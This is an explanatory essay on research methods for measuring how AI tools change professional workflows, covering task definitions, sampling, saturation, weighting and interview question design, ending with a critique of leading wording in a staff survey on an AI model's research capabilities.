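# Measuring How AI Tools Change Professional Work by Asking the Workers

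## What a change in a workflow is and how it can be observed

In interview and survey studies of AI at work, people describe how an AI tool has changed their daily work. University researchers, public bodies, employers and AI companies run these studies. Most concern knowledge work, in which people apply specialised training to non-routine problems, in fields such as law, journalism or software development. The tools are mostly generative AI. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) defines generative AI as machine learning systems that produce human-like content, such as text, images, program code or audio, in response to an input.

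A worker may use generative AI as a chatbot, typing a request and copying out the answer, or as an agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that split up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with little human supervision. The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters in practice to anyone studying work, because an agent may open an accountant's ledger and post the entries, while a chatbot gives the accountant text to paste.

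An occupation is a category, such as accountant, and a job is the post that one person holds with one employer. The economist David Autor treats occupations as bundles of tasks. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013), he defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. He distinguishes tasks from skills, the capabilities a worker brings to them, because a worker's tasks can change when a machine takes some of them over, even if the worker's skills stay the same. In interviews, it helps to define a task more concretely, as a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract clause or writing up a patient visit. A workflow consists of a job's tasks, their order, the time they take, who does them, and who checks and receives the result. A change in any of these is a change in the workflow.

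### One job, task by task

Take an invented accountant at a wholesaler who closes the books every month. The figures are fictitious and serve as an illustration only.

| Task | Minutes before the AI tool | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Collect statements, chase colleagues for missing invoices | 90 | 90 |
| Match bank entries to the ledger | 120 | 70 |
| Estimate costs that have no invoice yet | 100 | 100 |
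| Find out why spending differs from the budget | 110 | 60 |
| Write the commentary for management | 90 | 25 |
| Check the AI tool's matches and text | 0 | 45 |
| Answer the controller's queries | 30 | 30 |
| Accountant's total | 540 | 420 |
| Controller's own review of the file | 60 | 90 |

The tool saved 65 of 90 minutes on the commentary, or 72 per cent. Over the accountant's whole close, it saved 120 of 540 minutes, or 22 per cent, because she now spends 45 minutes on checking that nobody had to do before. For the accountant and the controller together, it saved 90 of 600 minutes, or 15 per cent, because the controller reads more slowly now that she can't tell which sentences a person wrote. All three figures are correct, so two studies of the same office in the same month could report savings of 72 and 15 per cent. Readers can only understand the difference if the researchers state which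 tasks and whose minutes they counted.

Minutes are also the easiest thing to ask about, which tempts researchers to stop there. The close could change in at least nine ways:

- Time per task, as in the table.
- Volume. The accountant closes three subsidiaries where she used to close two, and her hours stay the same.
- Order. She has the tool draft the commentary on the first day and looks for the explanations afterwards.
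- Who does the task. Researchers speak of augmentation when a person works on a task together with AI, and of automation when the person hands the task over. Tasks also move between people, for instance when a senior accountant keeps the matching that a junior used to learn on.
- Checking: who does it, how thoroughly, and against what.
- Quality. There may be fewer unmatched entries, or a commentary that reads better and explains less.
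- New tasks. She writes small scripts that she once had to request from the IT department.
- Dropped tasks. She no longer keeps her private spreadsheet of recurring explanations.
- Contact with colleagues. The 50 minutes she saved on budget differences were mostly phone calls to department heads, and it was on those calls that she used to hear about a supplier in trouble.

Some of these changes don't alter job titles, so counts of workers by occupation would miss them. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examines people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. Some of those tasks became a recurring part of how these people work with AI. OpenAI expects that if such tasks become regular responsibilities, jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same.

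### Reported, observed and caused change

Suppose the accountant tells an interviewer that AI saves her three hours a month. This is a reported change, based on a self-report, which is a worker's description of his or her own behaviour. The firm's time sheets show nine hours before and seven after, so the observed change is two hours. Suppose the firm also bought an automatic bank feed in the month the AI tool arrived, and a sister office with the same feed but no AI tool cut its matching time by 40 minutes. On that comparison, about 80 of the 120 minutes saved are the caused change, the part that would not have happened without AI.

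Researchers in this field therefore always have to distinguish between what workers report, what happened, and what AI caused. To establish what AI caused, they need a counterfactual, meaning what the same work would have looked like if the AI tool had not been available. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the accountant closes March only once, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, such as the sister office. Attribution means deciding how much of a change is due to AI and how much is due to other things. A headline like "AI saves accountants three hours a month" presents the change the accountant reported as the change AI caused, which in this example overstates the effect by more than half.

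Workers' expectations of change differ from their reports of it, but published summaries often mix the two. In July 2023, Woodruff and her co-authors held three-hour workshops with 54 workers from seven industries, who filled in cards about changes that might reach their field in the next one or two years. Most participants expected generative AI to do menial work under human review. The workshops are good evidence of what professionals expected eight months after ChatGPT's release, but they provide almost no evidence of changes that had already happened.

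A person's account of what AI has already changed can differ from their prediction of what it will change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The same executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

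### Two hospitals and the same scanner

The classic study of how a machine changes work is *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), by the organisational researcher Stephen Barley. It describes two Massachusetts hospitals that had each introduced computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays and computing to produce cross-sectional images of the body. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, Barley began watching the radiology departments months before the scanners arrived. He therefore knew how the radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and the technologists, who run the machines, had dealt with each other before the change. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study in detail.

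The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred in two technologists who did not. For three weeks the radiologist and the technologists moved towards solving problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists secretly taught the radiologists, who were anxious about mistakes and blamed the technologists for equipment faults. Eventually the radiologists withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions alone.

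At Urban, the other hospital, two radiologists knew CT, while the eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without explaining them, contradicted their own orders and took over the controls. After four weeks they tried staying away to make the technologists more independent. But the technologists had never been able to work out any method behind the orders, and they kept interrupting the radiologists in their office to ask what to do. The two groups began to consult each other only after the hospital had moved four technologists out and inexperienced radiologists had rotated in, and even then the radiologists stayed in the room.

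Barley also plotted the percentage of operating decisions that doctors made at each hospital over time, but this is the weaker part of his evidence. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed the data with a transformed outcome variable, a power curve instead of Barley's straight line, and fewer variables marking off separate phases. Under those assumptions, the two departments did not differ in how fast they handed decisions to technologists or in how many phases they passed through. Barley's study therefore does not reliably show a difference in the speed of change. Hunter's re-analysis does not affect Barley's accounts of who asked whom, who taught whom and who took the blame, which rest on months of observation. Those are the changes that matter for AI studies, and timing the scans would not have revealed them.

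### Task lists and surveys about tasks

Watching two departments for nine months is slow and provides little evidence about an economy. Economists who want to compare hundreds of occupations usually start from a ready-made list of tasks. In the United States that list is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which in 1998 replaced a Labor Department dictionary of job titles dating from 1939. O*NET's *task_statements* table has 18,796 rows, each with one task statement for one occupation. According to O*NET's *Task Statements* documentation, a task is "supplemental" if it scores below 67 per cent on relevance to the occupation or below 3.0 on importance.

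The list changes over time. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release included new data from job holders and occupational experts for 208 occupations, and emerging tasks for 49. A technical report from September 2026 outlines a plan to describe working conditions with 81 elements, including remote work and electronic performance monitoring, instead of 57.

Such a list gives interview studies a common set of units, so researchers can compare their results, but it cannot replace asking people. Autor, who has used O*NET and its predecessor extensively, describes himself as "at best only moderately comfortable" with them, because they are so complex and opaque that researchers have few constraints on how they apply and interpret them. He also has two worries, both relevant to studying AI, about any task measure that researchers assign to a whole occupation. Such a measure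 ignores all differences between the people in the occupation. It also describes the occupation at a fixed moment, so researchers who rely on it will understate change wherever tasks shift within occupations.

Both worries have turned out to be justified. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about their use of generative AI and linked the answers to detailed occupations and tasks. Use was spread across many occupations and tasks, yet within most of them fewer than half of the workers had taken it up. Two accountants with the same O*NET code may therefore have quite different workflows, one with AI in it and one without. As for change over time, Germany has asked workers about their main activities since 1979, and Autor reports that the shift in tasks up to 1999 came mainly from changes within detailed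 occupations, with movement of people between occupations playing the smaller part. (The German questions varied a lot from one round to the next, which makes the trend less reliable than one would like.)

Asking workers can also mislead researchers, as Autor found. For a 2008 survey, he and Michael Handel wrote a question about how much of the workday went on short, repetitive tasks, hoping to identify work that computers could take over. Cleaners, security guards and food service workers reported about as much of it as office clerks did, and transport workers reported substantially more. Their answers were sensible, because a delivery driver's day is repetitive to the driver, but computers of the time could not drive. Autor calls the attempt naive and suggests asking people which concrete tasks they regularly perform, then having outside experts judge what a machine could do. An interviewer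 would therefore ask the accountant to go through her last close step by step rather than ask her whether AI could do her job.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers who study AI at work draw on six main sources of evidence. One is the usage log, an automatic record of what a person did with an AI tool. Another is the randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the tool. A third is administrative records, the files an organisation keeps for its own purposes, such as time sheets, invoices and payroll.

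| Source | What a researcher can learn from it | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Order of tasks, reasons, checking, dealings with colleagues | Exact minutes; how common a change is; whatever the worker forgets or keeps back |
| On-site observation | What people do, including habits they no longer notice | The time before the observer came; work at other sites |
| Surveys | How common a change is, and among whom | Anything the questionnaire leaves out |
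| Usage logs | Exact times and wording of requests, in huge numbers | What happened before and after the request |
| Randomised trials | The difference the tool made to the outcomes under test | Slow changes, and changes outside the tasks in the trial |
| Administrative records | Output, hours and pay, often from years before AI | Who used AI, and why a figure moved |

It also matters who in a firm answers the questions. In 2026 the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and more than 22,000 workers across 13 countries. It asked employers how and why their firms adopt AI, and workers what using it is like. Employers can report changes in headcount, and in *The employment impact of AI*, which presents the first results from these surveys, few firms said AI played a major role in job cuts. But an employer is unlikely to know that an accountant now spends 45 minutes a month checking a machine's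 work. This may partly explain why executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw so little effect, although the effect may also have been small.

Usage logs don't rely on workers to remember or describe their own work honestly, and AI companies hold an enormous number of them. But they can't replace interviews, because they record only what happens in the chat window. For the accountant's commentary, a log would contain a request at 10:14 and an answer at 10:15. It would not show whether she pasted the answer, rewrote it or threw it away, and it would miss the controller's extra half hour, which is part of another person's day. Logs are also poor at showing which occupation a request belongs to. Bick and colleagues found that measures built on chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A request to summarise a document, for example, could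 come from a lawyer or a nurse.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran 19 semi-structured interviews between April and July 2024, in which the interviewer had a fixed list of topics but could follow up freely. A corporate lawyer said he now began by asking a language model which regulations might apply, and did his due diligence on the rules themselves afterwards. A log of his conversations with the model would show the search but not the due diligence. Another interviewee, whose employer had moved them into cybersecurity, relied almost entirely on a model both to propose security checks and to validate them. A log would show two ordinary conversations, and it takes an interview to learn that there was little or no other checking. Programmers in the group said they asked other people fewer questions when they hit a bug, and there is no record of the questions they didn't ask.

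All 19 interviewees were self-described power users, most of them recruited through technology forums or a data science group, so their answers cannot show how common what they described was. Rethink Priorities used the interviews to decide what to ask in the large surveys that followed.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has full access to the usage logs but decided that it also needed to ask users about their work. In April it started a monthly survey in which an AI interviewer questions a small random group of Claude users. It says that usage data show how people deploy AI and labour statistics arrive late, but neither captures how people experience the change. It invites only people with a personal Claude account at least two weeks old, so the survey leaves out everyone who never signed up.

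When an AI agent opens files, edits them and sends the result, its log can include steps that a chat log would miss. For an automated task, the log may be close to a full record of how the work was done. But it does not show whether the person who receives the result reads it, trusts it or quietly redoes the work, so a researcher has to ask or watch that person to find out.

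## Choosing whom to interview

To learn how AI has changed professional work, researchers could spend three months in one accountant's office studying the monthly close, interview accountants at forty firms about it, or talk to an accountant, a nurse and a lawyer about their own work. Each design suits a different question, and researchers go wrong when they use one design to answer a question that suits another.

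### One workplace, one profession or many

Researchers who study a single workplace can compare how different people describe the same piece of work. When a company closes its books, for example, they can interview the accountant, the controller who reviews her file and the department heads she no longer phones. Everyone there works under the same rules and with the same software, so these can't explain differences between interviewees. But researchers who study only one company can't tell which findings apply to accounting in general and which are specific to that company.

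An employer can also give a tool to people who would never have signed up for it. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports on a pilot at a large research organisation, which in May 2024 gave 550 employees a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The organisation used quotas to make the group resemble its whole workforce in age, gender, area of work and experience with AI, and emailed all 550 an invitation to a series of surveys. Sceptics also got a licence and an invitation, although they could still ignore the email.

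Interviewing people in one profession across many workplaces can show how employers affect their use of AI tools. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals at companies ranging from start-ups to multinationals. Some could not use generative AI at work because of their organisation's policy. Researchers who studied only one company could not have compared policies across employers.

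Interviewing people from many professions helps researchers find problems that different jobs share. *Context Collapse* (2026) selected 15 people who worked in a wide range of roles and used AI often. But with so few people in each role, researchers can't tell whether two answers differ because of the profession or the person.

### Where the names come from

Suppose the researchers want to interview forty accountants. An employer's staff list is the easiest place to start, and because the researchers know how many people are on it, they can count how many declined. However, the list contains only current staff, and an accountant invited by head office may wonder who will read her answers.

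Researchers can reach people at many firms through professional bodies, mailing lists and personal contacts. Cha and colleagues recruited 14 of their interviewees through their own networks, 16 through mailing lists for blind and low-vision professionals, and 9 through snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on. For a small, scattered group, there may be no other way to recruit. But friends of friends tend to resemble each other, and researchers can't tell how many people saw the invitation and didn't reply.

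Crowdwork platforms such as Prolific, whose members answer surveys for pay, supply respondents quickly. Anthropic used such platforms to find 1,250 professionals for AI-led interviews. But people who earn money by answering questions online are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) warns of this self-selection in its Prolific survey of public-sector workers, in which 70 per cent of the US respondents used generative AI. Bick and colleagues put the figure for all US workers at 45 per cent in May 2026, though part of the gap may arise because public employees do different work from the rest of the economy.

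The wording of the invitation can make this worse. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited on Prolific under the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes" and says this may have attracted people who already knew the technology. It suggests leaving AI out of recruitment material. An invitation to talk about "how your work has changed" is more likely to reach an accountant who tried the tool once and gave up. The researcher can still tell her that AI is the topic before she consents. Researchers who use these platforms also can't be sure that a person wrote the answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) compared responses from before 2022 with responses from after ChatGPT's release, across seven survey studies, and found a significant rise in AI-generated responses.

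AI companies can recruit users of their own products, which is much easier than finding them among the general public. Anthropic shows a banner inside Claude to a random selection of users, or emails those who mainly use their phones. The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos estimated in April 2026 that 4.3 per cent of US adults had used Claude in the past week. At that rate, researchers would have to question about 23,000 adults to find 1,000 weekly users. However, Anthropic's recruitment doesn't reach people who don't use Claude.

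Random sampling gives everyone in a population a known chance of selection, whether or not they like surveys or AI. Ipsos recruits the panel behind the 4.3 per cent figure by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* notes that this reduces self-selection. If a country keeps a population register, researchers can sample people from it and link their answers to official records, as economists have done in Denmark. This takes money and permissions, and people can still refuse.

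Bick and colleagues use a cheaper method. They draw respondents from a commercial panel of about 15 million volunteers, set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weight the answers to match official employment figures. Their results closely match government surveys on measures they had not adjusted for, such as earnings and working from home. They concede that panel members could still differ from other people in ways that nobody has measured. An interview study can adapt this approach by sending a short questionnaire to a broad sample and choosing interviewees, including non-users, from those who reply.

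### Who goes missing

Non-users are usually the largest group missing from the sample. Only about one in six of the detailed occupations in Bick and colleagues' data has an adoption rate above 70 per cent, so a study that recruits only "people who use AI at work" leaves out a large share of most professions. Researchers then can't learn why those workers don't use the tool. They also lose their best clue to how work would have changed without AI, because non-users in the same workplace have been through the same new software and staff cuts. The comparison is imperfect, since whatever put non-users off the tool may also affect how they work.

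Researchers can easily overlook people who have left the job. Suppose a firm had twelve accountants before it bought an AI tool and has nine now. If eight of the nine say the work has improved, a researcher who interviews only current staff will report 89 per cent. If the three who left would all have disagreed, the figure for the original twelve is 67 per cent. Researchers can avoid this error by asking for the staff list from before the firm bought the tool and tracing the people on it.

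Researchers who choose interviewees from a firm's staff list will miss the juniors the firm never hired. Anthropic's economists have reported tentative signs that hiring of recent graduates has slowed in the United States. If AI is the reason, the people it affected most have no workflow to describe. To study this effect, researchers need to interview recent graduates who are still applying for jobs and managers who decided not to fill junior posts.

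Some workers want to use AI but can't. A study of "users" excludes them, and a yes-or-no survey question about use groups them with people who tried the tool and disliked it. A screening questionnaire should therefore separate "I don't want to" from "my employer forbids it" and "nobody gave me access".

Studies miss older workers partly because fewer older people use AI. According to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, 66 per cent of Americans under 30 have used an AI chatbot, against 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* by interviewing 21 people in India, aged 57 on average, who were in or moving into "bridge employment", the paid work some people do between their main career and full retirement.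 But the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Upwork, Fiverr, Reddit and X, and chose people partly for the variety of AI tools they used, so they would still have had trouble finding older workers who avoid both AI and social media.

Disabled workers are often too few to appear reliably in a small general sample. In a 2022 survey of software developers that Cha and colleagues cite, 1.7 per cent reported being blind or having low vision. At that rate, a general sample of 39 developers would have about an even chance of including none. Without such developers in the sample, researchers would have missed that hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce, put them at greater risk than their sighted colleagues.

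A study that uses AI in its method may add to selection bias. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel based on human-AI collaboration. Those who thought they were likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who didn't, averaging 3.63 against 3.13 on the attitude scale, and a larger share of them were men. These were stated intentions, but recruiting for AI-led interviews would probably produce a similar bias.

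### The people who receive the work

The accountant can't say how long the controller spends on her file, so researchers have to ask the controller too. Managers know whether they have raised targets or left a post empty, and clients know whether they still learn anything from the commentary. Co-workers know which questions they are no longer asked. Cha and colleagues' interviewees relied less on sighted co-workers once they had AI, and only the co-workers could say what they did with the time this freed.

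Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) shows why it matters whom researchers interview. In about a quarter of the interviews, people indicated who gained from AI's productivity benefits. Most of these people named themselves, while 10 per cent said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. All of them held personal Claude accounts, and Anthropic acknowledges that such people may be more inclined to see the benefits as their own. Their managers, who have their own biases, might have given a different account of who gained.

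Researchers can find the right people by asking the worker for one recent piece of work and then for the names of those who checked it and used it. Researchers should not ask managers to nominate the workers, because managers are likely to pick people who are enthusiastic about AI tools.

### How many interviews are enough

Interviewers usually justify their sample size by citing saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new themes. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to Glaser and Strauss, who introduced it in 1967 for researchers who build a theory from their data and want to know when the theory has stopped changing. Others have since applied saturation to almost every kind of interview study.

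Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that tested when studies reach saturation. In the tests that used real interviews, this typically took 9 to 17 interviews. In one test from 2006, the first 12 of 60 interviews produced 88 per cent of the codes, the labels that researchers attach to passages. But 18 of the 22 sets of interviews and group discussions came from similar people, such as patients with the same disease, and most had narrow aims. For themes that run across different sites, *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* recommends 20 to 40 interviews at each site. Researchers comparing accountants, nurses and lawyers should therefore plan the number of interviews for each profession separately.

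It takes fewer interviews to identify issues than to understand them. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* examined 25 interviews and found that the first nine covered the range of issues, but understanding them in depth took 16 to 24. Interviewing nine accountants may be enough to learn that they check the AI's text, but it could take twice as many to learn why some check every figure and others only the totals.

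Even then, further interviews may turn up something new. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined five health studies with 30 to 70 online interviews each. After 15 to 23 interviews, the researchers had used 90 per cent of their codes, but they kept adding new ones until the last interview or close to it. Many of the late codes applied to a single person, so for most purposes the extra interviews added little. Researchers studying AI at work, however, may be interested in that one person, such as the only employee who lets a model both propose and validate security checks. The paper also found that looser interview guides required more interviews, so interviewers who want to follow up freely may need a larger sample.

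A claim that a study "reached saturation" deserves suspicion if the study doesn't explain how it established this. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of interview studies in health journals in which most articles gave no reason for their sample size. Of those that did, 55 per cent cited saturation, but none of these backed the claim with procedures from the study itself. Cha and colleagues said plainly that they had not sought complete saturation, because blind and low-vision developers are few and researchers already ask a lot of them.

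Saturation does not measure how common a theme is. If a share *p* of accountants has had some experience and researchers pick *n* accountants at random, the chance that at least one of them has had it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With twelve interviews, an experience shared by 20 per cent of accountants has a 93 per cent chance of coming up, and one shared by 80 per cent is practically certain to. If both make the list of themes, the list does not show which is more common. An experience shared by 5 per cent has only a 46 per cent chance of appearing.

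Counting how many interviewees mention an effect doesn't reliably show how common it is. If four of twelve randomly chosen accountants mention lost contact with colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole profession runs from about 14 to 61 per cent. In practice the estimate is even less reliable, because interview samples are rarely random and a person who doesn't mention something may not have thought of it. A huge sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct those other faults. In Anthropic's study of 80,508 people, 42 per cent gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity, and the company says that surveys with direct questions should confirm its findings.

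### From users to a whole profession

In the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, a monthly survey of Claude users, 86 per cent of respondents reported that AI had made them faster. If 40 per cent of a profession uses AI, and 86 per cent of those users save time with it, then about 34 per cent of the profession (0.40 × 0.86) saves time by using AI.

That total is best read as a ceiling. Anthropic dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied, and occasional users probably save time less often. If half of the profession's users are occasional and only 50 per cent of those save time, the total falls to 27 per cent. The total could instead be too low if the 40 per cent understates use, since people may not realise that a feature in their software is generative AI. The choice of profession affects the total even more. With Bick and colleagues' adoption rates, the same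 86 per cent would mean that 68 per cent of software developers save time, but only 9 per cent of licensed practical nurses.

The survey respondents were also an unusual group. After linking answers to usage data from May and June 2026, Anthropic had about 9,700 respondents. Roughly 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and 23 per cent worked in management, compared with 7 per cent. Only 12 per cent were women.

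Weighting can correct the mix of occupations. For example, a sample of 1,000 AI users with the same share in computing might report whether AI has changed the order of their tasks. The answers and adoption rates in this table are invented.

| | Computing | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of US employment | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Weight of each respondent | 0.13 | 1.37 | |
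| Respondents who say yes, unweighted | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| Respondents who say yes, weighted | 90% | 60% | 61% |
| Workers who use AI | 80% | 40% | 42% |
| All workers whose own AI use changed the order | 72% | 24% | 26% |

Each weight is the group's share of employment divided by its share of the sample. Weighting lowers the total from 69 to 61 per cent, because programmers no longer dominate it. Lowering it further, from 61 to 26 per cent, requires the share of workers who use AI at all, which has to come from a survey that includes non-users.

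Weighting also reduces precision. The 1,000 weighted answers give about the same precision as 760 unweighted ones, and the loss grows with the size of the weights. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of US employment but produce 0.7 per cent of conversations with Claude. In a survey with that make-up, each food preparation worker would need a weight of more than twelve.

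Weighting can't supply the answers of users who didn't respond, so the 26 per cent figure still depends on the assumption that the nurses in the sample resemble other nurses who use AI. Such an assumption can fail badly. In Anthropic's study of 81,000 users, most respondents in the management group were entrepreneurs using Claude to build a business. If researchers weighted such a group to match the country's managers, they would be using the answers of people running one-person start-ups to represent managers of hospitals and supermarkets.

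Yin and Ogut applied a similar correction to real data, using the occupations behind AI conversations instead of survey answers. Statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries ranked among the occupations most exposed to AI before the correction, but customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced them afterwards. The correction also shrank the estimated link between AI exposure and employment by 42 per cent with data from Microsoft Copilot and by 93 per cent with data from Anthropic. It does not adjust for which tasks people within an occupation choose to bring to a chatbot. Yin and Ogut add that more conversations from the same platform make the measure more precise without changing whom it represents. The same is true of more interviews with one company's customers.

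### When the AI company pays and recruits

Anthropic pays for its survey, recruits the respondents, has its own model interview them and decides what to publish. Each of these steps calls for care because Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people hear that AI saves time. Recruitment is the easiest step to examine. People who have given up on Claude won't see the banner, and people whose only account comes through an employer don't qualify. Anthropic also says it will use the answers to improve its models and services, so some respondents may treat the interview as customer feedback and talk more about the product than their work. An employer that surveys its staff about a tool it has just bought is in a similar position.

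In Anthropic's defence, it has access that outsiders lack, and it shares much of what it finds. It could match each respondent's answers with up to 20 of that person's own sessions. It has also released five rounds of data on which occupations' tasks appear in Claude conversations, and Yin and Ogut based much of their criticism on that data. Bick and colleagues note that Google has not made its task-level data public. Anthropic also publishes unwelcome results, such as the finding that a fifth of its 81,000 respondents worried about economic displacement, and it has separately surveyed Americans in general about their hopes and fears for AI.

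This defence is strong for the usage data, which outsiders can reanalyse, but weaker for the interviews, because nobody outside the company can invite the people who didn't see its banner. The results are more trustworthy when they compare groups of Claude users than when they describe a profession. Anthropic could go further by giving independent researchers access to its users and letting them draw the sample and commit in advance to which results they will publish. The researchers would still need to recruit non-users elsewhere.

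## Writing the questions

It is better to begin an interview with the job and bring in AI later. If the interviewer opened by asking the accountant how AI has changed her work, they would both be talking about AI from then on, and she would have little reason to mention the bank feed that arrived in the same month. The hardest question is what her work would look like without AI, so it belongs at the end, when she has gone through enough detail to answer it.

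| Part of the interview | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The job | How do you use AI in your job? | What are you responsible for, and what has changed in your work since last autumn? |
| The last real instance | What does a typical close look like? | Take me through the close you finished last week. What did you do first? |
| A critical incident | Is the AI tool reliable? | Tell me about a time the tool surprised you. What did you do next? |
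| A demonstration | Do you check what it writes? | Could you show me how you got from your first request to the text you sent? |
| Change over time | Has AI made you more productive? | Here is your file from March last year. Which steps did you do differently then? |
| The counterfactual | How much time does AI save you? | Suppose the tool had been down all last week. What would you have done about the commentary? |

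### From the job to the counterfactual

For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers about how they learn to use generative AI. The interviewer asked about each person's occupation and responsibilities, then what they understood by "generative AI", and only then how they used it. Some people can't easily tell a generative chatbot from an older one that follows fixed rules. Even with this precaution, the researchers had to drop two interviewees afterwards because they couldn't verify that the tools those people used were generative. They had also tried out their questions on a PhD researcher and a copywriter, which is an easy way to find wordings that people misread.

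The interviewer should ask about last week's close, because an accountant asked about a typical one will probably describe how it ought to go. Asking about a specific close may remind her of the invoice that didn't arrive until Thursday and the two figures she had to correct in the AI's commentary. The interviewer keeps asking what happened next until the accountant passes the file on, and then asks who received it. Many of these steps will have left an email or a saved file, so researchers can check her account later. The latest close may have been unusual, such as a year-end close, so the interviewer should also ask how it differed from the one before.

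A critical incident is a single event that went unusually well or badly. *Context Collapse* asked about the first time AI seemed professionally useful, the most frustrating interaction, and the most delightful or surprising one. It also asked what people had expected AI to do for them that had never quite worked out. Such questions bring up failures and workarounds that asking someone to walk through one ordinary week would miss. The answers don't show how often such events happen, because the questions ask for extreme cases. Counting these incidents as a sample of normal use will overstate how often the tool does very well and how often it does very badly.

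The interviewer then asks to see the work. In *Context Collapse*, 11 of the 15 professionals volunteered a demonstration or showed past work on their screens, and the other four demonstrated their prompting on request. All 15 used AI often and had signed up to a platform for user studies, so more sceptical professionals may be less forthcoming. The interviews produced detail that a general question rarely does. A research analyst asks for eight-sentence summaries because that gives him enough to cut down to the two or three he needs for a newsletter. A physician described a ward round on which nobody knew whether a patient with kidney disease could start a certain drug. He told the team to go on to the patient's next problem, looked the question up in an AI search tool, and had an answer by the time they had finished. The tool changed the order of the work, which he might never have mentioned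 if the interviewer had asked how much time AI saved him.

When the accountant demonstrates the tool to a researcher, she may check figures that she usually lets through, and she will probably pick a task the tool does well. It helps to ask her to open last month's conversation with the tool instead of starting a new one, though it may contain client data that she can't show. *Context Collapse* asked for screen-sharing only where it was appropriate and permissible. An interviewer can bring an invented set of accounts for people who can't show their own.

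Questions about change over time depend heavily on memory. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the company's employees estimate how AI affects their productivity now and how it did twelve months ago. They choose from eight answers: one for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done, so a respondent could easily infer that the company expects gains. The survey is better where it covers eleven kinds of task one by one and separates time spent from volume of output, since a person may spend the same hours on testing and write twice as many tests. An interviewer can go further by showing an accountant one of last year's files, so that she has more to go on than her general impression of AI.

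The counterfactual question is hard because the worker has to describe something that never happened. "How much time does AI save you?" leaves her to choose the comparison. Suppose she says the commentary takes her 25 minutes and would have taken 90 without the tool. If the interviewer asks what she would have done last week with the tool down, she may say that she would have written three lines in ten minutes, and that management would have been content. Or she might have asked a colleague, or left the commentary out. Anthropic asks a useful question of this kind, which is how much of the work people do with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Claude doesn't save time on that work, because nobody would have spent time on it.

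### Wordings that lead the respondent

Some of the best evidence on leading questions in this field comes from a survey of 16 staff at the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined the survey's questions in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

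The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and its first line described staff's answers as a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49. Five people chose other answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify what they had meant and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

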